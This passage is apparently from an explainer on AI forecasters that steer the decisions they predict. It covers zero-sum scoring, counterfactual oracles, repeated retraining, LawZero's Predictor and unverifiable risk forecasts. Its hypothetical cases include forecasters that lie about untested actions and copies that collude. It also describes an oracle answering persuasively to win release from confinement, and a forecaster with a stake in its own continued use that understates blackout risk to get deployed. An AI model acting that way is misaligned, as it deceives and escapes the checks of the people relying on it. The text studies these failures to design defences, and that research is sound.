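In the second row, the lie that worked for a lone forecaster fails because the company believes the rival, launches A, and finds out that the forecast of 20% was poor. In the third row, both forecasters lie and the company makes the wrong choice, but either forecaster could earn 0.09 points by switching to 50%. This pair of lies is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report.

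Optimism matters because it lets a single honest forecaster get a good action chosen. If the company used the less favorable forecast for each product, one false report of 20% would be enough to block A. The other forecaster couldn't get A launched by telling the truth, so the lie would go unpunished.

### What the theorems guarantee

Hudson proved that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium under the optimistic rule, the decision maker takes the action she would choose if she knew them too, and every forecaster is honest about that action. No symmetric scoring rule can achieve this with a single forecaster.

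Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit deciding whether to give extra care to a type of patient who has a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. A lone forecaster prefers that the unit withhold the care, because a 90% risk is easier to predict than a 20% one. It can claim that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, so the unit withholds the care and never tests the claim. If an honest rival also makes forecasts, the unit gives the care, and the forecaster that said 95% loses about 0.56 points.

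A decision maker may be unwilling to ignore the less favorable forecast. With two forecasters, she can use the average instead, if her preferences satisfy the assumptions of expected utility theory. With three or more, averaging can fail. Suppose A has an 80% chance of success and B has a 60% chance, but all three forecasters report 0% for A and 60% for B. If one of them switched to 100% for A and 0% for B, the averages would be 33% and 40%, so the company would still launch B. No forecaster can correct the mistake alone, though Hudson showed that the problem disappears if forecasters can act together to exploit a rival's lie. Another solution is to pick one forecaster at random and follow its forecasts.

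Hudson also proved that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this form can provide the guarantee, with or without an added amount that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Hudson concludes that the incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident, but one common training method comes close to producing it that way. Turtel and colleagues subtracted the average score of eight forecasts from each one's score, which is the same as subtracting the average of the other seven and multiplying the result by 7/8. That makes the method a zero-sum rule, which is why it didn't reward steering in the earlier example of training on live questions.

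A decision maker with two forecasters could also pay one for recommending an action, in proportion to how well the action turns out, and pay the other a Brier score for forecasting its result. The second forecaster couldn't influence the choice, and the two wouldn't need the same information. But the decision maker would have to put a value on the result to pay the first forecaster, whereas in Hudson's scheme she only has to decide which forecast she prefers.

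### Forecasts for actions that nobody takes

Under the main theorem, forecasters have no reason to lie about rejected actions, but their reports on those actions need not be accurate. Competition still limits the error, because if one forecaster's report for B is inaccurate enough, a rival can exaggerate B's chances just enough to get it launched and still be the more accurate of the two.

How tight this limit is depends on the scoring rule and on how close the choice is. For the two products, the rival would have to report just over 50% for B, an error of 25 points. Under the Brier score, the rival gains nothing by doing this if the other forecast for B is between 0 and 50%, so any forecast in that range can go uncorrected. Under the logarithmic score, the rival would gain if the other forecast were below about 8%. If B's true chance were 45%, the range under the Brier score would shrink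 to between 40% and 50%. The decision maker therefore gets fairly accurate forecasts for the actions she almost took.

The decision maker could make honesty about every action strictly optimal by taking an action the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. In equilibrium they never disagree, so she still takes the best action. But this relies on perfect forecasters. If their forecasts differed slightly because of rounding or noise, she might take a terrible action just to settle the disagreement.

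A safer approach is for the decision maker to choose at random among acceptable actions. Hudson proved that, under the optimistic rule and mild conditions on how she randomizes, forecasters are honest about every action that has a chance of being taken. Their forecasts also let her assign each action the same probability as she would if she knew the truth. For example, a hospital could use the better of two reasonable operations 95% of the time and the other 5%, and never use one that would probably kill the patient. Unlike the single-forecaster remedy of Chen and colleagues, this doesn't require the hospital to risk the deadly operation or to divide scores by the probability of each choice.

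A scoring scheme that removed the incentive to steer would be useful for training AI systems that act in the world. A developer can compare several answers to the same question, but she usually can't try several actions in the same situation. She might instead have a predictor forecast the results of the actions the system proposes, and reward the system according to those forecasts. If the predictor steered, she would be training the system to propose actions whose results were easy to predict.

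### Zero-sum training in a toy environment

Hudson tested the scheme with small neural networks in an environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probability of each outcome. A simulated user with randomly generated preferences chose actions at random, with a higher chance of choosing those with higher expected utility according to the forecasts.

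The training was designed to reward steering. The algorithm calculated how changing the forecasts would affect the user's choice, and took that effect into account when adjusting the model to improve its score. Hudson compared this with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, it competed against a slightly different version of itself, created by randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout).

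Without zero-sum scoring, the model became the most accurate of the three on the actions the user chose, because it steered the user toward predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and when it fell, the user's utility stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse the model's forecast for an action became, the more the model gained by making sure the user avoided that action. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy across all actions and the user's utility kept rising.

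A developer who checked only the forecasts that the user had acted on would have preferred the steering model. To avoid this, she would have needed to know the results of actions that the user didn't take. Hudson could calculate those results only because the environment was artificial.

In a second experiment, Hudson tried to remove steering from models that had already learned it. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as training that, like training on past events, ignores the forecast's effect on the user's choice. The dropout version removed steering faster and further than ignoring the effect did, and left the user better off. It also did better than the identical copy, but not statistically significantly so. Hudson speculates that when two forecasts for an action differ slightly, the more accurate one gains if the user chooses that action, which helps the model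 stop steering the user away from actions it predicts badly.

The results didn't change much when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more forecasters, trained the model on past data first, or stopped the user from choosing actions with below-median expected utility. They show that the mathematics holds up under an actual training algorithm. They are weaker evidence about advanced AI, because the networks could influence the user only through their forecasts. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson doubts that experiments with larger current models would reveal much about systems that pursue goals.

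### When the forecasters know different things

The theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If forecasters disagree, the incentive to steer can return. Suppose the rival knows nothing and says 50% for both products, and the company averages the forecasts. If the informed forecaster is honest, the averages are 50% for A and 37.5% for B, so the company launches A and both forecasters get zero. If the informed forecaster says 20% for A, A's average falls to 35% and the company launches B. The informed forecaster then beats its rival by (0.5 − 0.25)², or about 0.06 points, the same gain the lie would bring with no rival.

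As in a market scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is the square of its rival's error, so it has an incentive to steer the decision maker toward the action its rival is most wrong about. The gain shrinks quickly as the forecasters' predictions get closer, and is only 0.0025 when the rival is off by five percentage points. Hudson hopes that models of similar ability would have similar beliefs, so looking for such gains would rarely be worthwhile, but doesn't expect this to hold for sufficiently powerful models.

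Private information also changes what an honest forecast means. If the company launches A only when both forecasts are favorable, each forecaster can infer from a launch that the other had good news about A. Each therefore does best by reporting A's chance of success given that the company launches it, which may be higher than what it would otherwise report. Hudson conjectures that forecasters who share their reports over several rounds would converge on the same well-informed beliefs, but hasn't ruled out that they would mislead each other in the early rounds. After working on the problem extensively, Hudson wrote on Manifund, a research funding site, that a full solution probably doesn't exist without unrealistic assumptions.

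The dropout experiment is some evidence that small disagreements do no harm. But dropout makes two forecasts differ at random, so neither version is more accurate than the other about any particular action for long. Two companies' models, trained on different data, could have lasting advantages on different subjects.

### Copies of one model

Using two copies of one model removes most differences in knowledge, but each copy might reason that the other will report whatever it does. Its score would then be zero whether or not it told the truth, so scoring would give it no reason to be accurate. Hudson's solution requires each copy to treat the other's forecast as fixed. An agent following causal decision theory would do this, because the theory evaluates a choice only by what it causes, and one copy's report doesn't cause the other's. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that a model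 reasons this way and continues to.

If the copies care only about the score, they can't profit by colluding, because their scores add up to zero. They can profit if they also share a stake in the decision. Suppose each would gain 0.1 points from the launch of B. If both forecast 20% for A, the company launches B, and each copy gets 0.1 points from the launch and nothing from the score. If one copy told the truth instead, it would earn 0.09 points from the score but lose the 0.1 from the launch, so neither has a reason to switch.

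Even if its rival is honest, a single forecaster with a stake can get B launched under the optimistic rule by reporting 51% for B, and it loses only about 0.07 points by doing so. Competition makes this loss larger, and the designer can increase it further by multiplying all the scores, but she has to know roughly how large the stake is. Zero-sum scoring also doesn't restrain a forecaster with tools, which can act to make its rivals' forecasts fail.

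### Influence that the list of actions leaves out

Zero-sum scoring still requires forecast-invariance, so the list of actions has to be detailed enough that forecasts can affect the outcome only through the choice of action. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what she would order. The forecasts could still influence her choice of dish.

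Hudson showed that even if she lists every dish at every restaurant, she can find the best one with few forecasts by repeatedly splitting the list in half. She asks how satisfied she will be if her final choice comes from each half, keeps the better half, and repeats. The forecasters anticipate the later rounds, so they forecast her satisfaction with the best dish in each half. A list of 1,000 dishes takes ten comparisons. She needs only one comparison if she first asks a forecaster which dish she will end up choosing and then compares that dish with the rest of the list.

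A list can't help with influences she hasn't thought of or readers she doesn't control, so in the same post Hudson considers what zero-sum scoring achieves for ordinary, unconditional forecasts. One designated forecaster publishes its forecast first. The others see it and then submit their own, which stay hidden until the outcome is known.

In the funding example, with an influence of 0.5, a lone forecaster gained 0.04 points by saying 100% instead of 60%. Now, with a rival, if the first forecaster publishes 100%, the company's chance of success rises to 80%, the rival says 80%, and the first forecaster loses 0.04 points. If it publishes 60%, both forecasters get zero. Hudson proved that if any fixed point exists, all the forecasters report the same fixed point in every equilibrium.

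The order of the forecasts matters. Suppose the influence is 0.9 and the rival must commit to 60% before seeing the published forecast. The first forecaster can then publish 100%, raise the company's chance to 96%, and beat its rival by about 0.13 points.

Even in the right order, the scheme doesn't favor good outcomes. In the bank example, it removes the reward for declaring a run certain but leaves the forecasters indifferent among the fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Hudson calls this a second-best solution, which could still be disastrous depending on which fixed point the forecasters settle on.

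### Charging only for the error

In the funding example, the rival's score shows how well anyone could have predicted the outcome once the forecast was public. Boeken and colleagues estimate this from repeated outcomes, so they need only one forecaster.

Suppose the company launches product A in n similar towns, using the same forecast p for each, and a share m of the launches succeed. The company charges the forecaster

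(p − m)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The first part compares the forecast p with the observed success rate m. But m differs from the true probability q by chance, so with this part alone even an honest forecaster would be charged q(1 − q)/n on average, and more for unpredictable products. Subtracting the second part, an unbiased estimate of that amount, makes the expected charge exactly (p − q)².

Two launches are enough. If A has a 50% chance of success in each town, the charges are:

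| Successes | Probability | Charge for a forecast of 50% | Charge for a forecast of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.04 |

A negative charge is a payment to the forecaster. An honest forecaster also expects a charge of zero for product B, so it has no reason to prefer B to A. If the company takes several actions, it averages their charges, weighted by how often it took each action. Boeken and colleagues give a similar formula for quantities such as temperatures.

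The correction is essential when there are few outcomes. With ten launches and no correction, an honest forecaster's expected charge would be 0.025 points for A and about 0.019 for B, so a tenth of the original incentive to steer would remain. Boeken and colleagues confirmed in simulations with 2 to 46 outcomes that the corrected charge is right on average at every sample size, while the uncorrected charge approaches the right value only as the sample grows. Individual charges are still noisy. With ten launches of A, an honest forecaster's charge has a standard deviation of about 0.04 points, as large as the expected charge for an error of 20 percentage points.

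The scheme works in some cases where ordinary scoring rules fail. Under an ordinary rule, the suspicious board that dismissed any forecast above 80% led its forecaster to understate the new project's chances. Under this scheme, the forecaster loses no points by being honest, even though the board then chooses the less predictable project, and loses 0.01 points by saying 80%. The scheme also works when the forecast influences the outcome directly, provided that a correct forecast exists. If the company in the funding example were one of many similar companies that all received the same forecast, the forecaster would expect to lose 0.04 points by saying 100% and none by saying 60%.

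But the lowest charge the forecaster can expect is zero, and many reports achieve that. Suppose it lies about A, reporting 20%, and truthfully reports 25% for B. The company launches B and finds that forecast accurate, so the forecaster's expected charge is zero, the same as if it had been honest about both. The scheme gives it no reason to prefer honesty over lying, so the slightest preference for B would be enough to make it lie. In Hudson's scheme, a rival could profit by exposing the lie. Without a rival, the company would have to launch each product some of the time to test both forecasts.

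Canceling the reward for predictability also cancels a reward for knowledge. In the rainy town, the forecaster that studies the pressure charts and the one that says 50% every morning would both have an average penalty of zero. Zero-sum scoring still rewards a forecaster for knowing more than its rival. For the same reason, a forecaster can again improve its score by steering when forecasters know different things.

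The scheme can't be used for one-off events, because the formula divides by n − 1, which is zero when there is only one outcome. No other formula would work either. Any penalty based on a single outcome takes one value if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so its expected value is linear in q. The error (p − q)² contains q², so no such penalty can equal it on average for every q.

A designer might try to group one-off events that seem alike, such as the first-year survival of 20 start-ups. This works only if the events are all about equally likely. If ten of the start-ups have a 90% chance of surviving and ten have a 10% chance, a forecaster that knows this can forecast 50% for all 20 and expect no penalty. If it instead gives each start-up a separate forecast based on everything it knows, the designer again has only one outcome to score each forecast against.

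## Can a predictor be trained so that it has no reason to steer?

Zero-sum scoring and the penalty for error are both designed for a forecaster that would steer if steering raised its expected score, and they change the scoring so that it doesn't. A developer who trains the forecaster herself can instead try to keep the effects of its forecasts out of its training. She can score only the forecasts that nobody reads, retrain the model repeatedly on outcomes that she treats as fixed, or use no feedback from deployment at all.

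### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The accountant who might not receive her bonus did best by reporting the chance of bankruptcy in the cases where she would be paid. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the same effect. The paper's counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so its best report is the probability of the event if nobody reads the answer.

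For example, suppose a company's chance of raising its money is 0.3 + 0.5p when investors read a forecast of p, as in the earlier funding example with an influence of 0.5. If investors see no forecast, they are more cautious and the chance is 0.4.

The developer asks the oracle for a forecast, and a computer stores it without showing it to anyone. A random draw then keeps the forecast hidden with a probability of 1%. In these hidden rounds, nobody ever sees the forecast, and an automated program waits for the outcome and gives the oracle its Brier score. In the other 99% of rounds, the developer gives the oracle a reward of zero and switches it off before reading and publishing the forecast.

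The oracle's expected reward for a forecast of p is therefore

0.01 × [−0.4 × 0.6 − (p − 0.4)²],

which is highest at 40%. Publishing a forecast of 100% would still raise the company's chance to 80%, but the oracle would gain nothing from it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second copy affects the reward, so the incentive to influence the first disappears.

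Armstrong and O'Rourke worried about manipulative answers as well as inaccurate probabilities. They assumed that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would persuade people to release it from confinement, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. The oracle gains nothing from such an answer if, whenever someone reads it, the episode has already ended with a reward of zero. This argument requires an automated scoring program that the answer can't manipulate.

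Their second design restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers. A forecast in whole percentage points comes close to this, since it has only 101 possible values and none is a persuasive message. But the oracle receives its score after people have read the answer, so it can still raise its score with a self-fulfilling forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking the oracle questions in which naming an unlikely possibility could make it likely.

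### What hidden rounds leave out

The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, but most readers want to know what will happen once the forecast is published. In the example, it reports 40%, the developer publishes this, and the company's chance becomes 50%. Only a forecast of 60% would still be correct after publication.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from rounds in which nobody saw its forecast, and its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the others. For a company that would have earned 6, the network's public forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. A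 public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

For warnings, the gap between the forecast and the outcome is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes the answer will prompt action that makes it false. City officials who hear of an 80% chance of flooding if nobody acts can build a barrier, and they won't mind if the forecast then looks too high. Such a forecast is less useful to an investor who wants to know what will actually happen.

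Each hidden round also leaves someone without a forecast. If the developer hides 1% of the answers, she has to ask 10,000 questions to score 100 of them. She may prefer to hide only answers she can do without, but if she never hides flood forecasts, the oracle earns zero on every flood question whatever it reports. A system that can recognize those questions then has no incentive to answer them well.

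Some questions require someone to act without having read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors still test the treatment in the rounds where the answer is hidden.

The developer also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the draw hides the first one's answer, because the first oracle could predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. This restriction is serious for a model that thousands of people use, because hiding one copy's answer doesn't stop investors from reading another's. A single draw could hide all the copies' answers at once, but then every user would lose the forecast.

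Conditioning on a world without forecasts can also have side effects. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on how to use very capable predictive models safely, warns that getting more from a model requires conditioning on something less likely, which increases the risk of unsafe output. A 1% draw shouldn't cause this problem, because chance fully explains why nobody read the answer. But a user might ask what the world will look like in 2036 if nobody consults an AI forecaster before then. That condition is so unlikely that the model might mostly predict worlds in which a catastrophe or a global ban explains it.

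*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real hidden rounds by hiding the forecast only in a "planning world", a model that the system uses to choose its answer. People still receive every forecast, but each one is only as good as the system's model of a world without it. Training on past events also avoids withholding forecasts, but it may not determine how a model behaves on live questions. A counterfactual oracle, by contrast, has an incentive to answer live questions as if nobody would read them, because any of them might be a hidden round.

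That reason is weak when hidden rounds are rare. Suppose the oracle gains 0.01 points from some other source whenever the company succeeds. With a 1% chance of a hidden round, its best report rises from 40% to about 65%, because the expected penalty for a misreport is a hundred times smaller while the stake is unchanged. The developer could multiply the scores in hidden rounds by 100, which would bring the best report back to about 40%, but larger scores would also increase the reward for tampering with the scoring program. Hiding answers removes the incentive to steer that comes from the score itself, but not goals that the system acquired elsewhere.

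### Retraining until the forecast stops moving

A developer who wants forecasts that are correct after publication can't ignore how readers react to them. After each round of publication, she can train the model to match what happened, treating those outcomes as fixed, and then publish the new forecasts.

Suppose the model begins by forecasting 100% for many companies like the one above. Since f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, 80% of them succeed. Against a fixed success rate of 80%, the best forecast is 80%, so the developer trains the model to report that. This time 70% succeed:

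| Round | Published forecast | Resulting chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | −0.200 |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | −0.220 |
| 3 | 70% | 65% | −0.230 |
| 4 | 65% | 62.5% | −0.235 |
| Limit | 60% | 60% | −0.240 |

The forecast approaches 60%, the performatively stable report. If the forecast starts at 20% instead, it moves through 40%, 50% and 55% toward the same limit.

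In the table, the model's score gets worse in every round because the first version earned its high score by steering, and retraining gradually reduces the steering. A developer who looked only at live scores would conclude that retraining was damaging the model, and might go back to the version that forecast 100%. The procedure therefore works only if she doesn't use live scores to choose among the versions.

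Hardt, Mendler-Dünner, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic proved in 2020 that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the penalty for errors is smooth and curved strongly enough, and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. In the funding example, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by the influence. With an influence of 0.5, a model that starts 40 points away gets within one point in six rounds. With an influence of 0.9, it needs 36 rounds, which would take 36 years if each question took a year to resolve.

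They also showed that retraining may never converge if any one of the conditions fails. In the Covid-19 example, a forecast of 100% leads to no wave, so the model learns to report 0%, which leads to a wave, and the cycle repeats. Smaller adjustments sometimes help. If readers react so that f(p) = 1 − p, full retraining from a forecast of 30% alternates between 30% and 70%, but a model that moves halfway toward the observed frequency reaches the correct forecast of 50% in one step. No step size works in the Covid-19 example, because every possible forecast there is wrong.

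The original theory of performative prediction assumes that the data depend on a model's parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts repeated retraining to neural networks by assuming that the data depend on the model's predictions instead, which is closer to how readers react to a forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues found the same effect in other procedures that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing a forecast. Their version of repeated gradient descent converges to a fixed point under suitable conditions. In a prediction market where each trader has little weight, the equilibrium price is also close to a fixed point. They suggest that an AI trained this way could be safer, because it would be honest and wouldn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal.

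The model's starting forecast still determines which fixed point it reaches. In the bank example, retraining moves any forecast below 60% to 10% and any forecast above 60% to 90%. So the bank probably survives if the model starts at 59% and probably fails if it starts at 61%, even though nobody rewarded the model for causing a run. The starting forecast might simply reflect how often bank runs appeared in the news articles the model was first trained on.

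The developer also can't learn how readers react to a forecast without publishing it, and by then the bank may have failed. She could instead use a model to predict their reactions, provided that the model itself had no reason to favor one outcome.

### Training without feedback from deployment

LawZero wants to build such a model, the Predictor, as the core of a system called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a 2025 proposal and sets out the requirements and a safety argument.

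The Predictor receives a statement, such as "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad set of initial assumptions and a fixed dataset. A program first sorts the data into established facts, such as measurements and proofs, and "communication acts", which record who said what. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the dataset records only that the website made the claim, and the Predictor must judge whether the claim is true. LawZero hopes that a model trained this way won't copy the goals and deceptions found in human writing. Such goals could give it a stake in the outcomes it forecasts.

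The central requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that no part of training may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or would be expected to cause, once people use them. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning toward outcomes in the world, as well as training on users' approval, a practice that has helped make chatbots flatter their users.

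The rule extends to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to compare them only on fixed data. Suppose one checkpoint forecasts 60% for the companies in the funding example and another forecasts 100%. The second would score better after deployment, so a developer who chose between them by their error on live forecasts would pick the one that steers. The first would score better on a fixed dataset of past events.

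The Predictor may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. A later training run may also use a larger dataset that includes what happened after deployment. This resembles repeated retraining, except that the data can include the published forecast as one of the causes of the outcome. A later Predictor could learn that a company succeeded partly because investors had read a forecast of 100%.

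In practice, the ban would have to cover business decisions as well as code, because customers who kept the Predictor with the better live record would also select for steering.

### A mathematical test for favoritism

The ban on explicit signals describes what developers may do. Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, based on rearranging possible futures without changing the past or any initial probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its rearranged counterpart the same way. The ideal Bayesian answers also have this symmetry.

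Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor forecasts any probability between 25% and 75% for an upward move, that becomes the true probability. Requiring honesty would therefore not by itself stop a predictor from driving the number toward 10, because it could forecast 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever the number was above 10, and all its forecasts would be correct.

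The situation looks the same if up and down are swapped, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at 5 must forecast 25% at −5. It can't pull the number toward 10 from both positions. It could still hold the number near zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. The protection therefore depends on having enough symmetries to expose a preference, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyze how many a realistic case would have. They acknowledge that the symmetry is hard to test from a model's behavior and leave the exact relation between the two versions of the requirement to future work.

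A developer who follows the ban on explicit signals would still have to check what her particular algorithm does, given how Q-learning behaved in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

### How it would forecast its own effects

The Predictor's answers may no longer be correct if publishing them changes the world. To handle this, Bengio and colleagues treat publishing an answer as an intervention, an action whose effects the Predictor can forecast like those of any other. In the funding example, it can forecast an 80% chance of success if the system publishes 100%, and a 60% chance if the system publishes 60%. Both forecasts are well defined, and neither requires the Predictor to decide what to publish.

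A separate program, the scaffold, makes that decision. It looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(success, if the system publishes q),

where Q is the Predictor's answer. Only 60% passes this test. In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% all pass, and the scaffold can choose 10% because it brings the lowest risk of harm. The choice among fixed points then follows a written rule that people can inspect, whereas repeated retraining leaves it to the starting point. If no number passes, the scaffold may publish the one that comes closest. In the Covid example that would be 50%, which is wrong by 50 points.

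This solution depends on the Predictor answering accurately about forecasts that are never published. Suppose a Predictor had acquired a preference for bank runs. It could claim that publishing 10% would lead to a 30% chance of a run, and that only 90% was self-consistent. The scaffold would publish 90%, the forecast would come true, and nobody would test the claim about 10%. The forecaster that lied about product A also relied on its claim going untested. Zero-sum scoring would give a rival forecaster a reason to contradict such a lie, but Scientist AI relies on training that never produces the preference.

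The Predictor would also need training data in which forecasts influence events. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases of this kind and adding the results to the dataset. Whether a model could generalize from these cases to a financial panic is an open question.

### Withholding harmful answers

A predictor with no goals could still give a dangerous answer to someone who has them. The scaffold therefore uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before publishing an answer, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate how likely a specified harm is if the scaffold publishes the answer and if it doesn't. The scaffold withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds reaches a threshold.

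LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but also estimates that revealing this number has a 30% chance of causing serious harm, so the system returns "noprediction". If the risk of serious harm without an answer were 1%, the log-odds of harm with and without the answer would differ by about 3.7.

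The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is safe. If the question is whether a dam will burst, withholding the answer could be more dangerous than giving it, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis. People also have to specify the harm in advance, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question and do not resolve.

Many answers that are harmless individually may be harmful together. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects add up. The total increase of 10 would raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. The safety argument therefore needs a separate assumption that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable even if the Predictor gave the ideal Bayesian answers.

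### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

An imperfect Predictor might also misjudge the harms themselves. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its answers would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable total. They prove that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with similar loss, or training error, when Predictors are drawn at random as they are before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If one in a million Predictors with a similar loss were dangerous, and training could make dangerous ones at most 100 times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

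The proof takes only a few lines because most of the result follows from assuming that C exists. The bound is reassuring only if C and R are both small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They expect C to be small because of consequence-invariance. If training never rewards a Predictor for its effects, then training could favor dangerous Predictors only through an accidental link between being dangerous and something it does reward, such as accuracy.

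They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users by sending each of them 100 safety-critical messages. For that harm to occur, the Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000.

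Bengio and colleagues call this number illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number depends so heavily on independence that the example offers little reassurance. A neural network that has learned one false generalization, such as that flattering messages are harmless, might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If the mistakes always occurred together, the share would be 1%. The theorem doesn't determine where between 1% and 10^−20,000 a real model's share would lie.

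Bengio and colleagues reply that a low-loss Predictor would have to combine such errors with good answers elsewhere, and that inconsistencies between the two would increase its loss. This seems more convincing for elaborate deception, which has to fit many different situations, than for a simple blind spot where training data are thin. They exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from the argument, but a shared blind spot can look coordinated without any goal behind it.

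They offer a weaker result for readers who doubt the assumption about C. With enough training, the Predictor's answers approach the ideal Bayesian answers, so deploying it becomes as safe as deploying those ideal answers would be. The result does not cover a model that developers deploy before its answers are close to the ideal ones.

### What remains to be built and tested

The safety argument covers only goals that arise within the Predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. It also uses the ideal Bayesian answers as its standard of safety, and those may fail to reflect a danger that isn't evident in the data.

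Bengio and colleagues only partly answer the objection that a model might represent something internally that never appears in its answers. Their design includes an "Explainer", which proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language, and the Predictor must assign a probability to each. A false conclusion then has to fit a chain of statements that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could still hold information it can't express in such statements.

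The case for Scientist AI consists of proofs and informal arguments, without results from a trained Predictor. It specifies what the program that sorts facts from communication acts must achieve but doesn't include a finished algorithm. For the Bayesian part of the design, it cites a 2022 method for learning causal structure as an early implementation. LawZero says some of the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

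Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting an existing language model with their data format and training objective to see whether it becomes safer and more accurate, although they don't want to build the final Predictor from a model that has already learned to imitate people. Researchers could compare the adapted model's answers to "X is true" and "someone said X", or check whether it gives the same claim consistent probabilities in different languages.

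The safety bound is harder to test. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors among those with a similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it. If researchers drew 10,000 Predictors at random from one group and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95% confident only that less than about 0.03% of the group was dangerous, assuming they could recognize a dangerous Predictor.

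## Can an AI's probabilities be trusted on consequential questions nobody can check?

Most people who rely on an AI's forecasts didn't train it and can't change how its developer scored it. Suppose a company has built an AI system to run part of a national power grid. The company asks a different AI, the forecaster, how likely the system is to cause a deadly blackout in the next ten years, and will deploy the system if the answer is below 5%.

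The company can't check the answer before it has to decide. If it rejects the system, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. If it deploys the system, the result will arrive years too late, and investigators may blame a storm for a blackout the system caused. The worst blackout might destroy the company, leaving nobody to score the forecast.

### How the failures combine

Suppose the forecaster believes the risk is 10%, and the company will give it a Brier score only if the company deploys the system. If the company rejects the system, the forecaster gets no score, which is as good for it as a perfect score of zero.

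The forecaster may also have a stake in deployment, for example because the grid system runs on the same underlying model and training has left that model with a tendency to keep itself in use. And perhaps investigators would trace only one in five of the blackouts that the system caused, so that the record would show no harm in the other four cases. Neither the stake nor the faulty record changes the company's decision alone, but together they do:

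| Stake in deployment, in points | Blackouts traced to the system | Best expected total if the company deploys | Forecaster's best report | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | −0.09 | 5% or more | Reject |
| 0.05 | All | −0.04 | 5% or more | Reject |
| 0 | One in five | −0.02 | 5% or more | Reject |
| 0.05 | One in five | 0.03 | 2% | Deploy |

In the last row, 2% is an accurate forecast of what the record will show. If the company made many such decisions, 10% of the systems it deployed would cause a deadly blackout, but only 2% would have one on record, so the forecaster would look perfectly calibrated.

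The cases in the first three rows leave no record. A forecaster with no stake in deployment would also score best by reporting 5% or more if it believed the risk was only 1%. The company would then reject safe systems too and never discover the mistake.

The earlier remedies don't help much here. No company should deploy systems at random when it expects some of them to kill people. Zero-sum scoring and the penalty for error both require someone to observe whether the harm occurred.

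### When a judge supplies the missing answer

The company could score the forecaster against a verdict instead of the outcome. For example, a panel of engineers could study the grid system and rule on whether it would cause a deadly blackout. The panel could rule within weeks, even on systems that the company rejects.

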